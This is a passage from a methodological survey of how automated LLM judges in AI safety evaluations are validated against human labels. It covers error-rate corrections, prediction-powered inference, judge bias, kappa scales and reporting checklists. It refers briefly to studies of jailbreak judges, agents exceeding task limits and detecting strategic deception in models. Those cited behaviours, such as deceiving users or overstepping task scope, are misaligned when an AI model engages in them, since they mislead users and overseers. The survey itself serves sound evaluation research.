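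Researchers could instead estimate the error rates separately for each condition, but the samples are too small. The document conditions contain only one positive in total, which the judge missed. Sensitivity there is 0, specificity is 1 and J is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The sports examples contain 21 positives, and a single extra miss would lower the estimated sensitivity by almost five percentage points. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the judge really did better on sports than on finance or whether the difference was due to chance.

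The close match for finance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the error rates were estimated from the same labels. For all 320 answers together, the formula corrects the judge's 13.4% to exactly the human 14.7%, and it would recover the human rate for any judge with a J above zero. A fair test needs labelled outputs that were not used to estimate the error rates.

Crayton (2026) tried separate corrections on a larger scale in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer recorded whether the models made unsupported claims about these inventions. The scorer's rate was 11.3 points higher when a follow-up prompt insisted that the thing existed than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates from 48 responses to each prompt. The corrected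 difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Labelling 300 matched pairs of responses directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. This used many more labels, which came from another language model rather than from people. Still, the comparison shows that 48 labels per condition leave the difference very uncertain, even though the scorer's pooled F1 score was 0.92.

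### Where the uncertainty comes from

A corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge scored only a sample of possible outputs, and people labelled only some outputs to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues combine both in one interval. Write r for the judged rate among n outputs, b for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of human positives and negatives in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

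[r(1 − r)/n + b² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − b)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the sample of judged outputs, and the other two come from the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when the counts are low, such as adding one success and one failure before calculating each error rate, so 40 / 47 becomes 41 / 49.

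In Liu and colleagues' full experiment, the judge flagged 30.6% of 640 answers to finance examples. The corrected rate is 35.1%, with an interval of about 30% to 43%, compared with 27% to 34% for the uncorrected rate. The calibration set contributes slightly more than half of the variance, nearly all of it because only 47 positives were available to estimate sensitivity. Even an unlimited number of extra judged answers would therefore remove less than half of the variance. (The real interval is wider still, because the 640 answers are responses to only 64 questions and are not independent.)

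Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of human labels between negatives (m₀) and positives (m₁). The interval is shortest when m₀ is about (1/r − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)) times m₁. For the finance examples, this means about 0.6 negatives for each positive, while the audit had almost six. Researchers don't know an output's human label until someone reads it, so they can only approximate the best split, for example by reading more outputs from conditions where bad behaviour is common. Picking more outputs that the judge has flagged makes the judge look more sensitive and less specific than it is, unless researchers reweight the sample.

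Lee and colleagues tested the method on real data, using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They repeatedly split the votes at random, using 10% to estimate the judge's errors and 90% to test the corrected win rates. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so many real differences between models would have been too small to detect.

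Benchmarks differ in how prominently they report such corrections. *AuAu* (2026), which tests models for authoritarian leanings, reports corrected rates by default for open-ended answers. It resamples the human-labelled data along with the test results so that its intervals include the uncertainty about the judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge that flags too much, but it presents the uncorrected estimate as a main result and the corrected one only as a sensitivity analysis. Both approaches let readers see how much the judge's errors could affect the reported rate.

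### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in a random sample:

estimated rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human − judge) in the labelled sample

Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 outputs, or 12%, and people label 200 chosen at random. Of those 200, the judge flags 22 and people flag 30, because the judge misses ten positives and raises two false alarms. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (30 − 22) / 200 = 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The human labels alone would give 15%, with a margin of 4.9 points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 420 outputs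 to reach the smaller margin.

The method also works for scores. If people rate answers five points lower on average than the judge does, the estimate is the judge's average score minus five.

This method can correct Liu and colleagues' data in every condition, because it needs only the difference between the two rates and never divides by J. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the published rates for all 640 answers in each condition.

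| Condition (640 answers each) | Judge | Standard correction, pooled errors | Prediction-powered, 80 labels per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, examples | 30.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |
| Finance, documents | 0.6% | −0.6% | 0.6% |
| Sports, examples | 32.3% | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| Sports, documents | 0.8% | −0.4% | 2.0% |

The gap between examples and documents is at least 30 points by any of these methods, so the paper's main finding does not depend on the correction. For sports, though, the gap is 37.6 points with the standard correction and 30.3 with the prediction-powered one. The prediction-powered figure uses the labels for sports alone, but there are only 80 per condition, so a few different labels would change it by several points.

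A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

In the invented example, the human rate is 15%, and the judge's rate is 12% overall and 11% in the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 16%, as before, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate, 15%. The weight that minimises the variance is about 0.84, which gives 15.8%. A judge whose labels are unrelated to the human ones gets a weight near zero, so it has little effect on the estimate.

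In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the standard correction in large samples. The table gives the margin of error from their formulas, in percentage points, for a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, when people label 400 randomly chosen outputs and the judge labels a very large number.

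| Method | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 | ±2.1 |
| Standard correction | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 | ±1.6 |

When half of the outputs are bad, using the judge more than halves the margin of error. When 5% are bad, the standard correction is less precise than using the 400 human labels alone. Under the general condition Lee and colleagues give for their method, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are above about 85%. If both are 95%, it helps only when the base rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

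The standard correction has a larger variance, but it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the calibration set as elsewhere, while prediction-powered inference also requires the base rate to be the same. Suppose researchers calibrate the same 95% judge on an even mix of good and bad outputs, then use it where 5% are bad. The judge reports that 9.5% are bad. Its two kinds of error cancel out in the calibration set, so the average human-minus-judge difference is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves the 9.5% unchanged. The standard correction gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 5%, the true rate.

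How researchers choose which outputs to label also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation. Most of that work assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to the labels they have already seen. A team breaks this assumption if it keeps labelling until it has found enough errors or until agreement looks good.

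### Two-stage designs

Kim proposes treating the human ratings as the quantity of interest and the judge's ratings as a cheap aid to estimating them. In the first stage, the judge rates every output. In the second, people rate a subset that the researchers draw with known probabilities. The estimate starts from the rating that the judge's score predicts for each output, then adds the human-minus-predicted difference for each output that people rated, divided by that output's chance of selection:

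estimated average = (1/N) × [sum of predicted ratings + sum over human-rated outputs of (human − predicted) / chance of selection]

Here N is the total number of outputs. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. In a planned study, the researchers set the probabilities themselves, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but still valid.

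Researchers can read a larger share of some outputs than others if they weight each output they read by one over its chance of selection. For example, suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people read 100 flagged and 100 cleared ones. They find ten false alarms and three misses. Each flagged output they read stands for 10 and each cleared one for 90, so the estimated number of positives is 1,000 − 10 × 10 + 3 × 90 = 1,170, or 11.7%. Without the weights, the average difference between the human and judge labels would be (3 − 10) / 200 = −3.5 points, which would lower the judge's 10% rate to 6.5% when the rate should go up.

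The corrected rates given earlier for Staged-Competence training follow the same logic. The human labels for the benchmark EMERGE could also support this kind of estimate for the groups the researchers sampled.

Kim's formula also tells researchers how many outputs people need to read. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge, N the number of judge ratings, π the share of outputs that people also rate, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge. The two designs are equally precise when

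N / n* = 1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π) / π

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, a researcher who has 2,000 judge ratings needs 65 human ratings. With 400 judge ratings, the researcher needs about 92. The researcher always needs at least n* × (1 − R²) human ratings, which is 60 here, no matter how many outputs the judge rates.

A weak judge saves hardly any human work. Suppose the goal is to match 100 human ratings (n* = 100). With R² = 0.1, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 lowers the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With R² = 0.8, it lowers them from 33 to 25. R² also depends on the base rate. For the judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity, R² is 0.81 at a base rate of 50% and 0.45 at 5%. At the 5% base rate, people would have to read at least 110 outputs to match 200 human ratings.

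If the judge is less reliable on some kinds of output, people should read more of those. Kim works through an example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target precision equivalent to 200 human ratings. The best design uses 33 human ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. Reading the same share of both would take about 101, only about seven more. But a poorly chosen split, with 150 ratings of the first kind and 45 of the second, would take 195 ratings to reach the same precision, more than twice as many as the best design.

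R² has to come from a pilot study or earlier data. If that value is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings and a wider interval than planned, but the corrected rate will still be a valid estimate.

### Estimating the judge's bias and the result together

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, take a different approach. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and they propose a single statistical model that covers both the judge and the research question. In their main example, two models, A and B, each answer 50 questions, and a person and a judge both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The statistical model assigns each answer an underlying score:

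underlying score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and the model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The judge's bias is therefore 2β₁, and the difference between A and B is 2β₂. Estimated cut-points convert the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10. The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with initial assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. In the example, the judge is stricter than the person and model A is better than model B, and neither 95% range includes zero.

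This version assumes that the judge is equally strict with both models. Researchers can test that by adding a separate term for each pair of grader and model. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with two judges, each from the same family as one of the tested models. Each judge appeared to favour its own family, but the ranges of the estimates overlapped too much to be sure. In a safety study, the same kind of term could show whether a judge is more lenient with a fine-tuned model than with its control.

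Researchers can also use the model to find out why agreement is low. In another example, the person consistently gave higher scores than the judge. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general strictness from the predicted scores, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from a consistent bias rather than random errors. An ordinary agreement statistic does not separate consistent bias from random error.

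All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it would do on a real safety benchmark. The underlying scores have no natural unit, so researchers have to convert them back to grades or rates before readers can interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach can also handle pass-or-fail labels and counts of mistakes, so it can be used for misalignment rates. The approach's results depend on choosing a suitable statistical model, whereas prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the judge's errors arise.

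### When correction makes a result worse

Researchers who compare several models may want to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make a wrong comparison worse. With shared error rates, the correction only divides the difference between two models by J. If J is positive, this cannot change which model comes out ahead, so when the judge has the order wrong, the correction makes the wrong difference larger.

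Fiedler first simulated two models with a true difference of five points and a weak judge, with a J of 0.3 for model A. The bias of the shared correction grew as the judge became better at assessing model B than model A. When J reached 0.6 for model B, the corrected difference was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true value less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained comparatively stable.

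He then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, with Mistral Large as the judge. The rates here are shares of correct answers, and the differences are Gemma's rate minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
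| Standard correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Standard correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared error rates apparently came from Qwen's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful, because dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in Gemma's judged rate by about eleven. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval also missed the true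 value.

In maths, the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead over Gemma, although the two models were almost equally accurate. This happened even though the interval for the difference between the judge's J for Gemma (0.40) and for Qwen (0.52) included zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had higher J values, but the shared correction still produced a false lead in maths and the wrong order in biology.

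Safety judges' error rates can differ at least as much between settings. Liu and colleagues' judge had a sensitivity of 85% in their main audit and 41% in the audit of their other experiments. A judged rate of 10% becomes 10.6% when corrected with the main audit's error rates, but 24% when corrected with the second audit's, which found no false alarms. Correcting the other experiments' rates with the main audit's figures would therefore have left most of the error in place.

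One remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each type of output. If a judge makes more mistakes on long responses, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates for each range of lengths, correcting each range separately and averaging the results. But every additional group needs its own human-labeled positives and negatives, which brings back the problem of small samples.

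No formula can recover positives that a judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a judged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have measured the judge's sensitivity. The small jailbreak judge that never labelled an output compliant produced such a 0% rate. A nonzero rate can also be far off. If a judge catches only a fifth of the positives and never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

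When a judge raises almost no false alarms but misses many positives, researchers can report its rate as a lower bound. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports its overall rate of 10.91% this way and bases its comparisons on odds ratios. The odds are the share of positives divided by the share of negatives. The paper argues that if the judge has the same sensitivity in two conditions, that sensitivity approximately cancels out of the odds ratio. This holds only for rare behaviour. With a sensitivity of 50%, true rates of 10% and 2% give an odds ratio of 5.4, and the judge's labels give 5.2. True rates of 60% and 20% give an odds ratio of 6.0, but the judge's labels give 3.9. In both examples, sensitivity cancels exactly out of the plain ratio of the two rates, but only if the judge misses the same share of positives in each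 condition.

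## Which claims a given check can support

A human check that is good enough for one claim can be useless for another, even when both claims come from the same data. Safety papers mostly use a judge's labels to claim that a behaviour occurs, that it is more common in one condition than another, that it occurs at a particular rate, or that it is rare or absent.

### A behaviour occurs

Researchers need only a few carefully read transcripts to show that a model has done something. The automated judge only has to find candidates. Readers can discard its false alarms, and its misses don't matter once they have one genuine case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) an "existence proof", and their criticism of attack success rates does not apply to it. Betley and colleagues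 were defending this kind of claim when they argued that the exact size of emergent misalignment mattered little.

Flagged transcripts have to be read carefully. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports such a failure wrongly. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. But if a team reads 300 harmless transcripts that a judge has flagged, and has a 1% chance of misreading each as a real case, it will wrongly report three real cases on average. Having a second person read the transcripts, or publishing them, guards against this.

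### One condition is worse than another

Comparing two conditions requires the judge's error rates to be similar in both. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 2% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of them for either model. It wrongly flags 1% of model A's harmless answers and 6% of model B's, perhaps because B adds long warnings to its refusals. The judge then reports harmful-answer rates of 2.8% for A and 7.7% for B, although the models are equally safe. It agrees with people on 98.8% of A's answers and 93.9% of B's, so a check that pooled both models' answers would look excellent.

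A judge can agree with human labels equally often on two systems and still misstate the difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

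In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found that an automated judge's agreement with people varied widely depending on which model wrote the output. They repeated a study of hate speech written by language models, replacing the original human judges with GPT-5-mini, then labelled 100 random outputs from each of nine models by hand. The judge agreed with their labels on 87.6% of the 900 outputs. It disagreed on 36% of those from OPT, an older Meta model, and on none from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. These two newer models refused more than 80% of requests, which made their outputs easier to judge.

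Most of the errors on OPT were false alarms. In the original study, people labelled 310 of OPT's 1,836 outputs hateful, while the judge labelled 742 hateful in the repeat. If at least 19% of outputs were false alarms, they would account for about 350 outputs, before subtracting any misses. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from replacing human readers with a judge.

Detecting unequal error rates takes a fairly large sample from each condition. With 50 harmless answers per model, false alarm rates of 1% and 6% would produce about one and three false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 per model, the same rates would produce about 3 and 18. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends measuring errors for every pair of judge and tested model, because judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those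 from the same provider.

### The rate is a given figure

To support a claim such as "the model misbehaves in 5% of conversations", a paper needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on outputs where the behaviour is about as common as in the experiment, or on a sample reweighted to match. An agreement rate is not enough, even from a large sample. The table shows what 93% agreement on a random sample establishes.

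| Outputs checked | Disagreements | 95% interval for agreement | Possible error in the judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 86% to 97% | up to 14 points |
| 200 | 14 | 89% to 96% | up to 11 points |
| 500 | 35 | 90% to 95% | up to 10 points |

The last column uses the low end of each interval and assumes all the judge's errors go in the same direction. Even with an unlimited sample, the error could be as large as seven percentage points, which is more than a 5% rate.

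When harmful outputs are rare, the judge's specificity matters most. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2 of 100 harmless outputs. The 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0.5% to 7%, so a judged rate of 5% could consist entirely of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10 of 500 harmless outputs, the interval is 1.1% to 3.6%. With a sensitivity of 90%, a judged rate of 5% would then correspond to a true rate between 1.6% and 4.4%.

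Sensitivity is harder to measure when bad outputs are rare, because only the bad outputs in the sample count toward it. If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about ten bad ones. If the judge catches nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 60% to 98%.

### The behaviour is rare or absent

To support this claim, people have to read outputs that the judge passed, because any misses are among them. If a share p of the passed outputs are misses, a random sample of 50 contains none with probability (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. Researchers who find no misses in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of passed outputs are misses, which could still mean almost 600 misses among 10,000 passed outputs.

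| Passed outputs read, no miss found | Upper limit on the share of misses | Misses possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The rule of three approximates the upper limit as three divided by the number read when the readers find no misses. If they find one miss in 50, the limit rises to 9%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting such limits for surgical and other complications that have not yet occurred.

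In the hate speech study, the judge found no hate speech in GPT-5-nano's 1,836 outputs, and people found none in the 100 they read. This is good evidence that the model rarely produced hate speech in the test, but it is still compatible with a rate of 3%, or about 54 hateful outputs.

A judge's misses also weaken the evidence from a clean result, one in which no output is scored as harmful. Kaur asks how strongly a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark favours one harm rate over another. It favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. These rates count only the harmful outputs that the scoring rule would detect. If a judge detects half of the harmful outputs, actual rates of 1% and 0.5% become detected rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, and the factor falls from 14 to 3.7.

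### Whether human labels are the truth

All of these limits assume that people recognise bad behaviour. Their errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful, the judge is perfect, and people's only mistake is to label 3% of the harmless outputs harmful. People then report a rate of 4.9%, and the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 40%.

Some researchers, including Kim, accept human labels as the standard anyway. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) see no alternative to human judgment for questions that nobody can verify another way. They built their benchmark at Anthropic to test whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

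Opponents of this view argue that people are too inconsistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three frontier models, all given the same detailed definition of each harm. In conversations about non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on intent in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for the models. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38. The paper also examined 91 cases where the human and model majorities disagreed, and found two systematic errors by the human annotators.

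*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) supports the same view with labels on whether summaries contain invented facts. When people reconsidered disputed items, they often overturned the original human label, and the models' measured accuracy rose. But nobody reconsidered the items where the models agreed with the original label, so the procedure could correct human errors that had counted against both models but not errors that the models shared with the annotators.

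Models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples. Agreement among models doesn't establish what people think, either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of chatbot answers. When all twelve preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The voters may have been careless or wanted something else, or the models may share a bias, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

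TASTE gives some idea of why experts disagree. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement between researchers from different discussion pairs, so partners persuading each other would not by itself raise the estimate. Agreement was 53% before discussion, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 68% afterwards for preferences held with strong confidence. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal.

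The final benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Baig and colleagues reached that figure partly by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, so it overstates how well experts agree about proposals in general. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time. Choosing between proposals is probably harder than recognising instructions for violence, but people can misread a long transcript too.

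A second reading can correct a mistake, but it can't settle a disagreement about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that experts assessing the safety of AI answers disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. In such cases, averaging their ratings may produce a label that none of the experts would defend, and the reported rate of unsafe answers depends on whose standard the researchers adopt.

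### Judges that seem to beat people

Some studies report that a judge agrees with the human consensus better than people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) shows that this can happen even when the judge is no better than a person. Researchers usually compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, but compare people with other individuals. Pooling removes some individual errors, which makes the pooled label easier to match.

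If three raters and a judge are each right on 85% of yes-or-no labels, with independent errors, any two raters agree on 74.5% of labels, while the judge agrees with the raters' majority label on 80.7%. Comparing these two figures makes the judge seem more accurate than the raters, although it is equally accurate.

He et al. reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa. On the 200 commit messages (descriptions of code changes) that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When the researchers compared each person with the pooled ratings of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

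Selecting disputed items creates another problem because these are, by definition, items the raters did badly on. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 even with the fairer comparison. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the remaining two disagreed, the human "judge" also led, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline on every criterion, and newer frontier models were not consistently better. Selecting disputed items would also make comparisons on safety labels flawed, although these particular results may not carry over to them.

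A judge can agree with a human about as well as two humans agree with each other and still do poorly on the items where the humans agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, sorts what happens to the model's original claim into four categories. It reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to the fine distinctions between the categories. But where the two people agreed, the judge matched them on only 44.9% of items, so it had trouble with cases that people found clear. When the four categories were merged into two, keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched them on 85.2%.

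### What high agreement leaves open

An automated judge and a person can agree on a label that doesn't fit the paper's claim, as with the fine-tuned model's wrong advice about an electrical outlet. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended concept. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement with people supports only one part of it, convergent validity, which means that the scores match another measure of the same concept. If the human labels aren't valid themselves, matching them is little evidence that the judge's scores are valid.

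*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) shows that a kappa is weak evidence of which concept a judge measures. Two automated safety judges, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while a measure of factual accuracy agreed with WildGuard at 0.67. Accuracy and safety happened to go together in those answers, but they might not in others.

A more direct test is to change the property being measured and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit affected only the wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When a small edit changed the correct verdict, as determined by human annotators, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. A set of labelled examples would not reveal this weakness unless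 it included pairs that are nearly identical but have different correct verdicts.

A mismatch between the label and the concept can also create a false difference between conditions. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier claim that errors spread when AI agents can read each other's work. The judge's instructions were to flag any statement that contradicted the facts. In a later version of the experiment, the hallucination rate it measured was 28.9% for agents working without messages and 55.4% for agents that saw all their teammates' outputs. Many of the flagged agents were only reporting a teammate's mistake.

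Rodrigues had three other judges separate errors an agent asserted from errors it attributed to someone else. The difference in asserted errors was −2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to 0.4). People have not yet checked these new labels. A human check of the original judge would probably have found high agreement, because anyone following the same instructions would have flagged the same sentences.

A judge and careful human readers can agree from a transcript that a model told a user something false, but the transcript may not give them enough information to tell whether the model was strategically deceiving the user. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that says something false may instead be following a learned reflex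 or playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the scenario to see how the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs, which requires new experiments.

### Why "substantial agreement" settles nothing

Many papers describe their kappa values in words. *EUDAIMONIA* calls its kappa of 0.71 "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Landis and Koch described the scale's divisions as completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, uses their scale alongside a stricter one by McHugh. The table applies both scales to the invented judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

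| Base rate | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| 5% | 0.63 | substantial | moderate |
| 1% | 0.26 | fair | minimal |

The judge is the same in every row, so the labels describe the mix of outputs as much as the judge. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of items, but their kappa was −0.11, which Landis and Koch's scale would label "poor".

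McHugh's stricter labels for kappa values do not solve this problem. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh proposed them because it is dangerous to call 61% agreement "substantial" when a clinical laboratory could not accept 40% errors. This reasoning treats a kappa of 0.61 as 61% agreement, but it corresponds to about 80% agreement if both raters call half of the outputs positive, and to 96% if both call 5% positive.

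Verbal labels also leave out the uncertainty. With 90 distinct outputs, the interval around *EUDAIMONIA*'s 0.71 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.86, so the true value could be "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The kappa of 0.557 between the two annotators in So's study of profit instructions is "moderate" on one scale and "weak" on the other. A reader can't tell from either word whether the judge's errors could have produced the result.

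### What "we manually verified the judge" tells a reader

If a paper says only that someone checked the judge's labels by hand, a reader can conclude that someone looked at some of the labels and saw nothing bad enough to stop using the judge. This makes gross failures less likely, such as a reversed scale or a judge that flags every refusal, but it does not quantify the judge's errors.

Even perfect agreement on a small random sample is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. If a paper's authors labelled 20 randomly chosen outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with every one, the judge could still be wrong on up to 14% of outputs. If 5% of all outputs were bad, there is a 36% chance that the sample contained no bad outputs.

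A reader can still accept that the behaviour occurs if the paper prints convincing transcripts, because the reader can judge those directly. A difference between conditions is credible if the judge's errors are unlikely to differ enough between those conditions to explain it. A gap of 30 points is often large enough, but a gap of 5 points usually isn't. A reported rate shows only how often this judge applied the label, so a rate of zero means only that the judge flagged nothing.

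## A minimum reporting standard

Several groups have proposed rules for using and reporting LLM judges, and older medical checklists include many of the same requirements. The proposals differ on which statistic to report and whether a judge has to reach a pass mark. Most leave out details that mattered in the checks described so far, such as whether the human readers could see the judge's verdict.

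### What existing proposals require

Fiedler ends his study of correction methods with a seven-item checklist. Authors should state whether and how they corrected a rate, treat estimates for one model separately from comparisons between models, describe the calibration set, and explain what each confidence interval covers. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J and, for a comparison, the difference in J between the models. If these figures are poor, authors should weaken the claim rather than pick the estimator with the most favourable result. The checklist doesn't cover who labelled the outputs or what the labellers could see.

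The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol from Norman and colleagues has five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main figure.
2. Swap the order of the two answers to measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness.
5. If its reliability over repeated runs is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

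The second and fifth steps apply only to judges that compare two answers, but most judges in safety papers score one answer at a time. The fourth step can't replace a check on a paper's own outputs, because Norman and colleagues themselves found that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another.

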